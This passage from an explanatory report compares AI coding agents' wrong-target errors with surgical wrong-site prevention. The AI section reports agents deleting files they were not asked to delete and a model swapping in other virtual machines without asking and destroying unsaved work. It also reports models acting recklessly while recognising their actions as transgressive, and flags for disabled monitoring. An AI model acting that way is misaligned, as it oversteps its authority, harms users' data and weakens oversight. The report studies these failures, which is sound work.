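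A second benchmark tests whether agents can find a target from evidence instead of its name. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) moved a file from one software project into a folder of another, where its links to other code no longer worked. They gave the agent the folder and told it to remove the file that didn't belong. An agent could identify the file by checking those links, but some agents didn't check and deleted the wrong file.

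The benchmark combines this job with three other file tasks: deleting a named file, moving a function into a new file, and moving a function into an existing file. In 3.5 to 24.0% of runs across the four tasks, agents deleted at least one file they had not been asked to delete. These deletions include over-scope errors as well as wrong targets. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the stronger pairings, made such deletions in 12.0% of runs.

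The harness also made a difference here. With GPT-5 in the open-source harnesses smolagents, OpenHands and Agno, the rates were 24.0%, 16.5% and 12.0% respectively. Agno failed 72.0% of these tasks, so its rate may be lower only because it got less done. The paper also reports that agents read too few or too many files in 98.5% of runs, but this shouldn't be taken as a rate of wrong targets.

Do and colleagues also tested written rules about inspecting files and staying within the task. With the rules, the rate of unrequested deletions, averaged over all the benchmark's tasks, fell from 7.0% to 4.5% in OpenHands but rose from 3.3% to 5.0% in smolagents. Combining selected rules with special-purpose editing tools lowered the rate to 4.4% in OpenHands and 2.5% in smolagents. Agents in OpenHands could still bypass the new tools by using the ordinary file editor or shell.

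### What the AI companies measure

AI companies test for destructive behaviour before releasing a model and describe the results in a *system card*, a report on the model's safety. These tests use newer models than the academic benchmarks, but their results usually combine actions on the wrong target with other kinds of destructive behaviour.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a test of whether a coding agent can finish a task without overwriting the user's changes, which the testers plant in its workspace. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in the family, did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and equally well on a measure that also required completing the task. The agent is in the right workspace throughout, so this is closer to a test of over-scope errors.

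The same card describes a clear wrong-target error in OpenAI's internal use. A user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines, labelled 1, 2 and 3 in the card. Sol could not find those names where it looked, so it substituted machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking. It killed active processes and forcibly removed working folders, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be lost. A failed lookup can prevent this kind of error, but only if the agent treats "not found" as a reason to stop.

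OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a test in which models used workplace applications such as email, web browsing and project management. The test included ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, which can lead to wrong-target errors, but every task could be completed safely. Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%. When the models also received OpenAI's policy on when to ask for confirmation, as they do by default for users, both rates were 0.0%.

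The destructive category alone may miss some wrong targets. An email to the wrong Alex would more likely count as unauthorised communication or disclosure of data, because it destroys nothing. Even with the confirmation policy, Astra's rates were 1.4% for unauthorised communication and 4.5% for "data exfiltration" (the card's term). Neither figure separates messages sent to the wrong recipient from messages the agent should not have sent to anyone.

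OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff. It kept each earlier conversation, had the new model generate the next turn, and used another model to simulate tool responses. A monitor graded the behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Astra received 34 flags at that level (0.063% of tasks) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

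Those flags also cover disabled monitoring, leaked data and attempts to bypass security controls. The method may be particularly weak at finding wrong targets because the monitor judges the model's written reasoning, and an agent that mistakenly believes it is working in staging can produce reasoning that looks responsible. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of tasks, against 2.8% for Sol, so some of its good behaviour might not carry over to real work. However, the reduction in serious flags remained when OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed this awareness.

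Anthropic's system card from April 2026 lists two evaluations of destructive behaviour, one with a simulated backend and one that replays Claude Code sessions. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the final Mythos model's rate of destructive attempts in production was 0.3%, and that Mythos was less destructive than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code evaluation.

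Some of this behaviour would continue even if the agent always identified its target correctly. In a June system card, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 still sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its analysis of the model's internal activity indicates that the model recognises these actions as transgressive while taking them. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes a case in which a user asked an agent to end one evaluation, but it shut down all evaluations for all users, despite specific warnings to be careful.

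OpenAI has also compared its models with a competitor's on an internal benchmark of difficult business tasks, including some where the model might delete data. Astra produced unintended outcomes 74.7% less often than Claude Fable 5.1. This relative figure can help a company choose between models, but it doesn't measure how likely either is to cause damage.

### What developers report in real sessions

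*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions instead of constructed tasks. The sessions came from 1,639 repositories whose developers had made their logs public. A language model searched the logs for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed claims that the log didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes. Human experts reviewed a sample of 200 and judged 93% of them genuine.

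Of these episodes, 2.87% involved an "operational execution error", such as a malformed command, an incorrect path or a test run against the wrong target. That is about 460 episodes, or one for every 44 sessions. The category includes errors other than wrong targets, but it also misses some wrong-target errors. The paper gives committing work to the wrong branch and deploying the wrong page to a live site as examples of damage to a project, not of operational errors. An agent that misunderstood which file the developer meant could fall under "misread developer intent", which accounts for 26.95% of episodes. The share of episodes involving a wrong target could therefore be higher or lower than 2.87%.

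Operational errors tended to recur. When two consecutive sessions in the same repository both had a problem, an operational error in the second was about four times as likely as usual if the first also had one. An unfixed faulty path or setting would produce this pattern, though the study did not trace the cause of each repetition.

Agents corrected about a fifth of the operational errors themselves. Tang and colleagues link this to the error messages that such mistakes often produce, so the rate probably doesn't apply to failures that produce no message.

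Serious damage was rare. In 90.5% of episodes, the developer lost only time and trust, and 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a repository's Git history and deleted uncommitted work. The count of 11 is approximate because the model's severity grades matched the experts' grades in only 64% of sampled cases.

### Why tests and ordinary use give different rates

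A stress test measures what an agent does once a hazard is present. Most UnderSpecBench prompts have an ambiguous target, and the database trials by Kaya and colleagues include a hidden hazard. In ordinary work, the error rate also depends on how often such hazards occur. If *p* is the share of tasks with an unclear target, *a* the chance that the agent acts on such a task, and *w* the chance that its action then affects the wrong object, the share of all tasks with errors caused by unclear targets is *p × a × w*.

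For the least specified targets in UnderSpecBench, *a* is 0.595 and *w* is 0.751. If one real task in a hundred were equally unclear, and the agent behaved exactly as it did in the benchmark, it would hit the wrong target through ambiguity in about 0.45% of all tasks. The 1% used for *p* is only an illustration. The real value would vary greatly between a developer who names every file and one who writes "clean up the old stuff".

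The two kinds of study also differ in what they can detect. The benchmark's script can find a wrong change even if the agent reports success. Tang and colleagues could count only the errors that a developer noticed and objected to in the conversation, so their data omit any that the developer fixed by hand without comment or discovered a month later. Developers who watch the agent can also stop it before it does damage. Of the episodes with a visible resolution, 91.49% were resolved only after the developer pushed back. The low rate of damage therefore partly reflects the developers' supervision and may not hold for agents that run unattended.

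A low rate can still mean many losses if enough people use the agent. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports a destructive behaviour rate of 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's internal simulation, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. At 0.019%, a million similar tasks would include about 190 destructive actions. Sol came into general use in July 2026. That month, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded reports that Sol had deleted users' files and entire working databases without their consent.

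## The surgical protocol step by step, and where each step fails

The Universal Protocol has three steps. Staff verify the patient, procedure and site in advance, the surgeon marks the site, and the team pauses for a final check just before incision. The rules for hospitals are now in the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025), in force since January 2026. That chapter replaced an older one without adding requirements, according to Stanton (2025). For surgery in doctors' offices, the Joint Commission's *National Patient Safety Goals* (2025) still uses the name "Universal Protocol" and gives reasons for the rules.

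| Step | Who does it | When | What they compare | What stops the operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Staff chosen by the facility, with the patient if possible | From booking until the patient enters the operating room | Patient, consent form, records, images | Missing or conflicting information |
| Site marking | The practitioner accountable for the procedure, or a qualified delegate | Before the procedure, with the patient if possible | The intended site with the patient's account and the records | No explicit rule; some hospitals add one |
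| Time-out | The whole team | Immediately before incision | Each member's understanding of patient, site and procedure | Any unresolved question |

Much of the evidence on how these steps fail comes from Pennsylvania, which in 2007 was the only US state that required hospitals to report near misses as well as harmful errors. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Insight into Preventing Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) traces most wrong-site errors to one of two problems. In *misinformation*, a record lists the wrong side. In *misperception*, the records are right but someone in the operating room confuses left with right, or sees what they expect to see. Of 155 wrong-site procedures, 25 resulted purely from misinformation, 45 resulted purely from misperception, and the rest were mixed or unclear. Misinformation usually enters before the patient reaches the operating room, where verification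 may catch it, but misperception usually starts inside the room, when only the mark and the time-out are left to prevent an error.

### Verification before the procedure

The Joint Commission suggests verifying when the office books the procedure, at any tests before admission, on arrival, and before the patient leaves the preparation area. Each facility decides who collects the information. The original 2003 protocol, as summarised in *Pathologist performed fine needle aspirations & implementation of JCAHO Universal Protocol* (Siddiqui, 2007), also called for a check whenever one caregiver handed responsibility to another.

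Staff check the patient's identity using at least two identifiers, such as a name and a record number, but not a room number. They then check that the medical history, signed consent form, anaesthetic assessment and labelled scans belong to this patient, agree about the operation and match what the patient expects. They must resolve anything missing or inconsistent before the procedure starts. Hospitals must use a standard list for this step, but they don't have to record that they used it for each patient.

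An identity check can fail when staff ask patients to confirm a name instead of asking them to state it. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Doing the "Right" Things to Correct Wrong-Site Surgery* (2007) opens with a woman who answered when a nurse called a name in a waiting room. She said yes when a physician addressed her by first and last name, consented when the physician explained a spinal injection, and said yes again when another nurse repeated the name and spelled the surname. After the injection she remarked that this was a lot of trouble "to have a tooth out". She was a patient of the oral surgery practice next door, and apparently nobody had asked her to say who she was and why she had come.

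The usual advice is therefore to ask questions that the patient can't answer with a yes. During visits to six Pennsylvania hospitals, observers heard a staff member ask a patient, "we're doing your left ear, right?" The patient could answer that with a yes, and could also mistake "right" for the other ear.

A check can lapse if everyone assumes someone else is doing it. *A survey of surgical team members' perceptions of near misses* (Haugen, Murugesh and colleagues, 2013) covered 275 staff at a Norwegian hospital that did not yet use time-outs. Only the nurse anaesthetists routinely checked identity before each operation, and the other professions seemed to rely on them. Of the respondents, 38% had at some point been unsure who the patient was, and 81% had been unsure of the site or side. Those figures cover careers that averaged 19 years, so we can infer little from them about how likely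 such uncertainty is in any one operation.

### When the records agree and are wrong

Comparing records can expose an error only if at least one of them is right. This is a serious limit, because Stahel and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30% of wrong-site and wrong-patient cases begin before admission.

In one Pennsylvania case, the schedule listed a hernia repair on the right. The patient indicated the right side, staff marked it, the consent form said right, and everyone in the room acknowledged a time-out for the right side. The surgeon opened the right side and found no hernia. The team then checked the patient's history and physical examination notes and operated on the left. The report implies that these notes had the correct side before surgery and that nobody had compared them with the other sources.

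Agreement between records is also weak evidence if staff copied one from the other. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory reported the impression that errors on consent forms usually came from someone relying on second-hand information, such as the operating schedule, rather than from the surgeon and patient both confusing left and right. A consent form filled in from the schedule will match it even if the schedule is wrong.

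Sometimes the original source is wrong. In one case, someone switched two patients' pathology results at dictation, and a surgeon removed a thyroid gland that had no cancer in it. Clarke (2011), in *Quarterly Update*, compared 431 Pennsylvania reports with 21 recommended practices for preventing wrong-site surgery. An operation based on a wrongly dictated pathology report was one of only five cases that none of the practices covered.

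Errors of this kind are common in ordinary notes. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory cites a review of 100 patients' notes at a British eye hospital that found 44 left-right mix-ups in 32 sets of notes. Staff had corrected only 19. None of the mix-ups led to an operation on the wrong eye. But a correction in one document often didn't reach the others, because hospitals had no consistent way to track every copy.

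When the records disagree, staff still have to work out which one is correct. In one case the patient, the family and the consent form all indicated the right foot, but X-ray films from another hospital were labelled left. The team took a new image in the operating room, which resolved the discrepancy because it showed the ankle itself. The right side was correct, and the other hospital had reversed the markers on its films. A majority vote among the sources would have been correct here but wrong in the hernia case. Clarke's list accordingly has the surgeon resolve discrepancies from primary sources. The patient's answer doesn't automatically override the others, since patients are sometimes wrong too.

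Verification does seem to catch many errors. In a set of detailed reports from late 2007, 8 of 12 near misses involved wrong information from the surgeon's office at booking, compared with 1 of 6 completed wrong-site operations. Staff had used a checklist in all 12 near misses but in only 4 of the 6 completed operations. This suggests checking removes most booking errors before surgery. However, six cases are very few, and hospitals had returned only 56% of the requested details on time.

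### Marking the site

At a minimum, hospitals must mark the site when a procedure could be done in more than one place and the wrong one would matter, as with limbs, fingers, skin lesions and levels of the spine. The Joint Commission doesn't require a mark if the surgeon is removing both of a pair, such as the tonsils. Its rules for office-based procedures also don't require one if the practitioner stays with the patient continuously between deciding on the procedure and performing it.

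A licensed practitioner who is accountable for the procedure and will be present for it must make the mark. In limited circumstances, the practitioner can delegate marking to a supervised trainee, an advanced practice nurse or a physician assistant, who must also know the patient and attend the procedure.

The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes the mark as the patient's "voice" after sedation. Staff should therefore make it while the patient is alert and can object, and only after checking the documents. Most of the detailed rules respond to a known way for the mark to disappear or mislead:

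| Rule | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| Mark the skin, not a dressing, cast or sticker | The dressing comes off and takes the mark with it |
| Use permanent ink | The mark washes off when staff clean the skin |
| Write "YES" or initials, not an "X" | A reader takes "X" to mean "not this side" |
| Mark only the correct side | A "no" on the other side is a second mark to misread |
| Keep the mark visible after draping | The team can't compare the mark with the place it is about to cut |
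| Have someone who will be present make it | The person who knows what the mark means is elsewhere |

Stahel and colleagues describe a forearm operation where the first two failures occurred. An intern marked the dressing, which came off before surgery. A resident then wrote on the skin with an ordinary pen, but the writing was hard to read and washed off as soon as staff prepared the arm. Finally the senior surgeon used a permanent marker, and that mark lasted. Washable ink is also dangerous because a surgeon who knows that marks often wash off may see bare skin and assume that a mark used to be there.

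Stahel and colleagues recommend adding the surgeon's initials to show who is responsible, unless the surgeon's initials are N.O.

The Joint Commission's current text is less specific than this and lets hospitals choose the wording of the mark. The mark must be unambiguous, consistent across the hospital, and permanent enough to remain visible after cleaning and draping. Adhesive markers aren't allowed on their own. In the 2003 version, as Siddiqui reproduces it, the Commission suggested initials, "YES" or a line for the incision, warned that "X" may be ambiguous, and told staff not to mark other sites without a separate medical reason.

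Surgeons haven't always followed the basic rules. During the Pennsylvania visits, three years after the protocol became mandatory, one surgeon walked up to a patient and drew a small "X" on the right side of the neck without speaking to the patient or looking at the record. The observers also saw drapes cover marks that nurses had made. Some staff argued that only a surgeon could mark accurately, and others that nurses paid more attention. The Advisory called whether surgeons or nurses should make the mark an open scientific question, and recommended that the surgeon confirm any mark a nurse makes.

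A mark on the correct side can still mislead the next person who reads it. Before one operation for melanoma, a nurse wrote "L" on the patient to show that the lesion was on the left, but wrote it some distance from the lesion. A radiologist took the "L" to mark the lesion's location and injected the contrast agent there. The rules call for a mark at or near the incision to prevent this kind of misreading.

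Moving the patient can hide a mark. One patient needed an operation on the right Achilles tendon and another on a knuckle joint of the left hand. Staff marked both sites correctly while the patients lay face up, but turning the patients over hid the marks, and the surgeon performed each procedure on the wrong side. In *CORESS feedback*, a column of confidential reports by surgeons, one surgeon describes placing a mark high up to keep it out of the surgical field. The surgeon couldn't see the mark when uncovering the patient to inject local anaesthetic, and injected the wrong side. The patient was conscious but sedated and didn't object, which reassured the surgeon.

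Stray marks also cause problems. A patient with several fractures may still have ink from an earlier operation, and fresh ink can rub off a marked limb onto another part of the body. Rohrmeier, Abudan Al-Masry and colleagues (2022), in *A standardized marking procedure for ENT operations to prevent wrong-site surgery*, chose green ink after finding that a black dot could be mistaken for a mole or other skin change.

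The Joint Commission's marking rules don't say who should stop an operation if there is no mark. The German clinic in Rohrmeier's study added a rule that staff could not take an unmarked patient into the operating room. In a case Clarke describes, where no such rule applied, a nurse brought in a patient without checking for a mark, and the team cleaned and draped the wrong leg. They noticed during the time-out, before any incision.

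### Fingers, vertebrae and hidden organs

A mark on the correct side of the body can still be too imprecise. Stahel and colleagues give the example of a surgeon who marks the correct hand but not the finger or joint, and then fuses the wrong joint. A surgeon who marks the correct knee or elbow can still cut the ligament on the wrong side of the joint. The remedy is a more precise mark that specifies the surface, the digit or the individual lesion.

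In spinal surgery, marking the correct level on the skin isn't enough, because the surgeon can lose track of it while cutting down to the vertebrae, which look much alike. The surgeon therefore places a needle or other marker at the exposed bone and takes an X-ray during the operation to count the levels. Clarke's list requires a marker that cannot move and a reading by a radiologist as well as the surgeon, because surgeons have sometimes misread the images. At the hospitals the Pennsylvania observers visited, spinal surgeons took the X-ray but did not have a radiologist confirm it.

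Imaging matters most where the other checks are unlikely to catch the error. Clarke judged that it might have prevented 61 of the 431 errors: 46 operations at the wrong spinal level, 14 stents in the wrong ureter (the tube from kidney to bladder) and one removal of the wrong rib. In most of these cases he found no other practice on the list that would have helped. Other checks can miss a wrong ureter because the surgeon chooses the side after the operation has begun, while looking through an instrument, and the others in the room may not be able to see it. In an earlier review of 20 wrong-side stents, the team had held a time-out in six of the cases.

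Some surgical sites can't or shouldn't be marked. Ink doesn't work on teeth or the moist lining of the mouth, and it may leave a permanent tattoo on a premature baby. Internal organs have no skin to mark, and some patients refuse to be marked. Hospitals must have a written alternative for these cases. Surgeons may also use imaging, for instance to check that they are closing the duct of the gallbladder and not the main bile duct.

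Rohrmeier and colleagues devised an alternative marking system for ear, nose and throat surgery, where most targets are out of sight. A doctor puts a thick dot on the skin as close to the organ as possible and writes a standard abbreviation for the procedure on the patient's shoulder, such as "TE" for removal of the tonsils or "TO" for partial removal. All 12 surgeons in the survey found the system workable, but only seven said they checked for the mark just before cutting. The study did not measure whether the system reduced errors.

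### The time-out

A designated member of the team, often the circulating nurse, starts the time-out immediately before the incision. The circulating nurse works outside the sterile area and so can handle the records. The surgeon, the anaesthesia staff, the circulating nurse, the operating room technician and anyone else involved from the start must take part. They must agree on at least the patient's identity, the site and the procedure. The hospital then documents that the time-out took place.

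In its guidance for office-based surgery, the Joint Commission adds that the team suspends other activities as far as possible and doesn't start the procedure until it has resolved every question or concern. The hospital edition lists the requirements without this explanation.

When a patient has more than one procedure, the Joint Commission requires a time-out before each only if a different person takes over. Stahel and colleagues recommend one before every additional procedure, even if the same surgeon continues. Under either rule, an anaesthetist who numbs a nerve before surgery needs a separate time-out, because the surgeon performs the operation. Teams often skipped this time-out. Clarke counted 109 wrong-site anaesthetic injections among the 431 Pennsylvania reports for which a formal time-out might have helped.

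The time-out also has to come late enough. One team agreed during its time-out to operate on the right knee, but the surgeon then put the left leg into the holder and inserted a needle into the left knee. In an emergency operation to drain blood from the skull, the team held its time-out before cleaning the skin and agreed on the left side, which was correct. The patient's head was positioned with the right side up, and the surgeon cut there.

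A later time-out can also fail if the team only listens to the words. In another Pennsylvania case, staff had correctly marked a patient's left knee, but the surgeon lifted the right leg and a nurse cleaned and draped it. Nobody noticed the mistake during the time-out. Clarke's remedy is to find the mark in the draped area and refer to it during the time-out. He judged that this might have helped in 300 of the 431 cases (70%). He was working from short written accounts after the event, so the figure counts opportunities to catch an error and doesn't estimate how many errors the practice would prevent.

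### What the WHO checklist adds

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published its Surgical Safety Checklist, which many hospitals now use alongside or instead of the Universal Protocol. It has three parts: one before anaesthesia, a time-out before incision, and a "sign out" at the end of the operation.

The WHO time-out covers more than the target. According to *No signs of check-list fatigue*, the team members introduce themselves and confirm the patient's identity, the procedure, the site and the availability of essential images. The surgeon, anaesthesia staff and nurses then describe any critical events they expect and say roughly how long the operation will take. The WHO encourages hospitals to adapt the list, and one Swiss hospital's version had 21 items.

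Stahel and colleagues object to this growth because they think items such as antibiotics and blood clot prevention distract the team from the core check that it has the right patient and site. The Joint Commission has shortened its own minimum for the time-out to identity, site and procedure. In 2003 the time-out also had to cover the patient's position and the availability of implants and equipment. Staff now check implants and equipment during verification.

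The case against longer agendas is plausible, but some evidence counts against it. *No signs of check-list fatigue* found that when hospitals added a second briefing during the operation, the first one improved in quality. But that study tested an extra briefing, not a longer list of items in the same one.

### Time-outs on paper and in the room

A record of a time-out shows little about what the team did. PSQH's *Preventing Wrong-Site Surgery in Minnesota* describes a review of wrong-site cases in which the hospital had reported a time-out. The time-outs often had few features of an effective one, and in some cases the operating surgeon had not taken part.

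The Pennsylvania observers saw how this happens when they watched one or more steps of 48 procedures. Only the nurses seemed consistently engaged. In one procedure, a nurse completed the time-out and nobody responded. Up to a minute later, the surgeon asked whether they were going to do a time-out, and the nurse said they already had. In another, the surgeon asked for a scalpel after the nurse announced the time-out, and was cutting by the time the nurse had named the patient and the procedure.

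Studies that send observers into operating rooms give a wide range of results, partly because they measure different things:

- *Quality Improvement in Surgery Combining Lean Improvement Methods with Teamwork Training* found that teams attempted the WHO time-out in 85 of 96 operations (88%) and the sign out in only 16 (17%).
- In *Adherence to the WHO surgical safety checklist*, observers watched 72 time-outs at a Swiss hospital. Teams completed nearly every item in 96 to 100% of them.
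- A review by Freundlich in 2020, cited in Patient Safety Solutions' *Poor Timeout Compliance Ring a Bell* (2020), found at least one actively distracted team member in 10.2% of time-outs.

The Swiss result shows that high compliance is possible, but the teams knew that someone was watching and may have done the time-out more carefully than usual. Staff openly acknowledged the observers in 21% of the sessions.

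Counting completed items can also hide poor attention. One study of 591 operations, summarised by Periop Leader, scored whether the team covered each item (adherence) separately from whether it did so purposefully (fidelity). Adherence was about 96%, while fidelity was 77 to 81%. Fidelity was lower in operations that later had delays, but adherence was about the same whether or not there were delays. The study examined delays, mostly from missing or faulty equipment, not wrong-site errors.

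Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap. In *Awareness and implementation of the time-out procedure among surgical teams*, a survey of hospital staff in Zhongshan, China, respondents averaged 76% on a knowledge test, but teams carried out the time-out only 45% of the time. The paper points to hierarchy, workload and weak supervision. Surgeons and staff on late night shifts were among those with lower rates.

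### Errors that a complete time-out misses

Even a time-out that covers every item can fail. *The timeout procedure in pediatric surgery* (Muensterer, Kreutz and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this at a German hospital. In 120 operations chosen at random from 1,800, two senior surgeons made deliberate mistakes while reading out the patient's details, such as saying "left" for "right" or naming a different operation on the same part of the body. The parents had consented, but the rest of the team had not been told. A student or other observer noted whether anyone objected.

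The researchers had expected the team to catch more than 90% of the errors. It caught 54%.

| Planted error | Caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's name | 10 of 15 | 67% |
| Site or side | 9 of 15 | 60% |
| Procedure | 7 of 16 | 44% |
| Allergy | 7 of 14 | 50% |
| Gender | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| Age | 9 of 30 | 30% |

The team caught 26 of 46 errors, or 57%, in the Universal Protocol's three core items (name, site and procedure). The groups are small, so the true detection rate for site errors could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 84%.

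The results may understate how much the teams noticed. The ethics board required the surgeon to correct each mistake at the end of their part of the time-out, so the nurses, who spoke last, had less chance to object. Some people may also have noticed an error and taken it for a slip of the tongue. The surgeon knew the correct side throughout, and a genuine error might have come with other clues, such as the wrong leg on the table. But the setting also favoured detection, since the teams completed every item of the time-out in all 120 cases.

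The hospital also had a rule against handing over a scalpel before the end of the time-out. Other hospitals have introduced similar barriers. After a wrong-site operation, one in Pennsylvania stopped fitting the blade to the scalpel until the team had finished. Such a rule would have stopped the surgeon who cut during the nurse's announcement. It ensures that the time-out happens first, but the German results suggest it doesn't make people listen.

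Failures of this kind have occurred in Pennsylvania, where 427 wrong-site errors and near misses were reported from 2004 to 2006. In 31 of those cases, according to Stahel and colleagues, a formal time-out did not prevent wrong-site surgery, so skipped checks don't explain every such error. These figures don't give a failure rate for time-outs, because nobody counted all the time-outs in the state or all the errors they caught.

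### Noticing and speaking up

In the German experiment, anaesthetists made 64% of the catches, nurses 28%, trainee surgeons 6% and medical students 1%. Muensterer and colleagues suggest that anaesthetists did well partly because they have their own lines to speak in the time-out and depend less on the surgeon. The researchers didn't ask people why they had stayed silent, so it is unclear how many missed the error and how many were reluctant to correct a senior surgeon.

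The form of the time-out can make it easier for team members to stay silent. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory points out that staff ask the patient to state the procedure, but read it out to the surgeon and ask only for agreement, which many surgeons did not give. Clarke's list has every team member state what they understand the operation to be, and withhold agreement until the surgeon has dealt with any concern.

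An objection also has to change what the surgeon does. Among the detailed 2007 reports that recorded whether the surgeon responded to a team member's specific concern, the surgeon did so in all 11 near misses but in only one of four completed wrong-site operations. The numbers are tiny, but one report shows the problem clearly. A patient was due to have a hernia repaired on the left, which matched both the documents and the mark. A team member questioned the side as the surgeon prepared to operate, and the surgeon said to proceed. The surgeon then repaired the right side and discovered the mistake when filling in the chart.

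## What surgical site verification has been shown to achieve

The Universal Protocol probably prevents some wrong-site operations, but nobody has reliably measured how many. Staff do catch errors during verification and the time-out, as the Pennsylvania near misses and the German experiment showed. It is much harder to show that this reduces wrong-site operations, because they are very rare and hospitals report them unevenly.

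### How rare wrong-site surgery is

The usual estimate of how often wrong-site surgery happens comes from a 2015 review by Susanne Hempel and colleagues, which covered 138 studies of wrong-site surgery, objects left inside patients and surgical fires. Becker's ASC's *Surgical never events* gives the review's median for the United States as 0.09 wrong-site operations per 10,000, or about one in 111,000. MDedge's *Communication failures behind many surgical ‘never events’* gives the national total as around 500 a year.

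Neily, Soncrant and colleagues (2018) note in *Assessment of Incorrect Surgical Procedures Within and Outside the Operating Room* that the estimates behind that median ranged from 0 to 3.9 per 10,000. Estimates in older reports ranged from 0.09 to 4.5 per 10,000. Researchers quoted in Medical Xpress' *Report reviews incorrect surgical procedures at Veterans Health Administration facilities* (2011) attribute this 50-fold range to different settings and definitions. The table shows how much the definition can affect the estimate.

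| Estimate | What counts as a case | Rate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Kwaan and colleagues, 1985–2004 | Non-spinal errors that reached a malpractice insurer | 0.09 |
| Veterans hospitals, 2010–2017 | Any reported error in an operating room, including a wrong or expired implant | 0.53 |
| The same hospitals without the implant errors | Mainly wrong side, site, level or procedure | 0.29 |

The first row shows the malpractice claims study that Stahel and colleagues cited, in which Mary Kwaan and colleagues searched the records of one large insurer. According to AHRQ (2006), the US health research agency that supported the work, they found 40 wrong-site cases among 1,153 malpractice claims and 259 other insurance losses. They excluded 15 spinal cases and compared the other 25 with about 2.8 million operations, which gave a rate of one in 112,994. This rate matches Hempel's median almost exactly,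 but it may not be independent support, since the study falls within the years that Hempel's review covered and could be one of its sources.

An insurer hears about an error only if someone makes a claim or the hospital expects one. A patient who had a harmless injection on the wrong side may never complain. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory found a higher error rate in the state's mandatory reports than Kwaan did, although its comparison included near misses. According to Stahel and colleagues, near misses made up 56% of the 427 Pennsylvania reports, which leaves about 188 errors in 30 months.

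Kwaan's rate is also lower because it leaves out spine surgery, where surgeons often find it hard to identify the right vertebra. Stahel and colleagues cite a survey of 138 American neurosurgeons in which 35% of those with more than five years in practice had operated at the wrong level of the lower spine at least once. A quarter of all respondents had cut into the wrong side of a patient's head at least once. These figures cover whole careers, so they don't give a rate per operation, and they come only from surgeons who chose to answer.

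AHRQ PSNet's *Wrong-Site, Wrong-Procedure, and Wrong-Patient Surgery* notes that Kwaan's figure covers only operating rooms. In the veterans hospitals, 105 of the 277 errors from 2010 to 2017 happened elsewhere, such as at the bedside or in a radiology suite. The higher national estimate of 1,300 to 2,700 a year includes such procedures, which helps explain why it is several times Hempel's 500.

### How many past errors the protocol might have prevented

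Kwaan and colleagues had medical records for 13 of the 25 non-spinal cases and judged that the Universal Protocol might have prevented eight of those 13 errors (62%). With so few cases, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 32% to 86%.

A later study of veterans hospitals was more favourable. According to *Surgeons respond well to wrong site stories*, researchers examined 308 investigations of incorrect procedures from 2004 to 2013 and found that 48 of the errors (16%) would have happened even if the team had followed every part of the protocol.

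The 62% and 84% figures do not establish how many errors the protocol prevents. *Interventions for reducing wrong‐site surgery and invasive clinical procedures*, a Cochrane review, notes that Kwaan's result depends on the researchers' judgement in hindsight. Someone who knows that the surgeon opened the wrong knee can easily see which check should have caught the error, but the people in the room may not. The German experiment showed that even a complete time-out can miss many errors.

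Kwaan concluded that hospitals should keep the checks simple. In HealthDay's *Cases of 'Wrong-Site Surgery' Are Rare*, she questioned whether 20 redundant checks would be worth the effort and argued that staff could do more good by preventing infections, bleeding and sponges being left inside patients. Her argument depends partly on wrong-site surgery being rare, so it would be weaker if the claims data missed most cases.

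### Rates before and after the protocol

The best way to measure the protocol's effect would be to randomly assign some hospitals to use it and others not to. The Cochrane reviewers, whose searches ran to January 2014, found no such trials. From more than 6,500 references, they accepted only two studies. Both used a weaker design called an *interrupted time series*, in which researchers record the error rate at several points before and after a change. The researchers then check whether the rate dropped suddenly when the change came in, and whether its trend became steeper or flatter.

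One of the two studies tested training instead of the Universal Protocol. A university hospital in Taiwan collected its cases of wrong-tooth extraction from 1996 to 1998, then trained junior dental staff using those cases, new guidelines and feedback. Each year before the training, staff pulled the wrong tooth in 0.025 to 0.046% of extractions. In the next three years they made no such error in 28,084 extractions; the earlier rate would have produced roughly nine. Chance probably doesn't explain a drop that large. But the study covers a single hospital, with three yearly figures before the training and three after, and the last year before the training was unusually bad, so some improvement might have come anyway.

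The other study did test the Universal Protocol, on about 22,700 neurosurgery patients at a university hospital in Peoria, Illinois. A simple comparison showed significantly fewer wrong-site operations in 2005–2011 than in 1999–2004. The Cochrane reviewers then re-analysed the yearly rates:

- The drop when the protocol came in was 0.078 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a drop of 0.176 to a rise of 0.02. Chance could explain it.
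- The slope changed by +0.031 percentage points. The positive sign means that the decline became flatter after the protocol began.

The rate had already been falling steeply before 2004, for reasons nobody has identified, and was close to zero when the protocol took effect. The simple comparison therefore attributes to the protocol a decline that began before it. The checks may still have helped keep the rate low, but a rate near zero has little room to fall further. The Cochrane review rates both studies as low-quality evidence and calls the protocol's effect unclear.

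Reports with no comparison group add even less evidence. The same review describes a series of over 112,500 procedures in which patients signed a diagram of the surgical site instead of having their skin marked. There was one wrong-site operation, which is almost exactly the rate Kwaan found across ordinary hospitals in data mostly from before the protocol existed.

### The veterans hospitals

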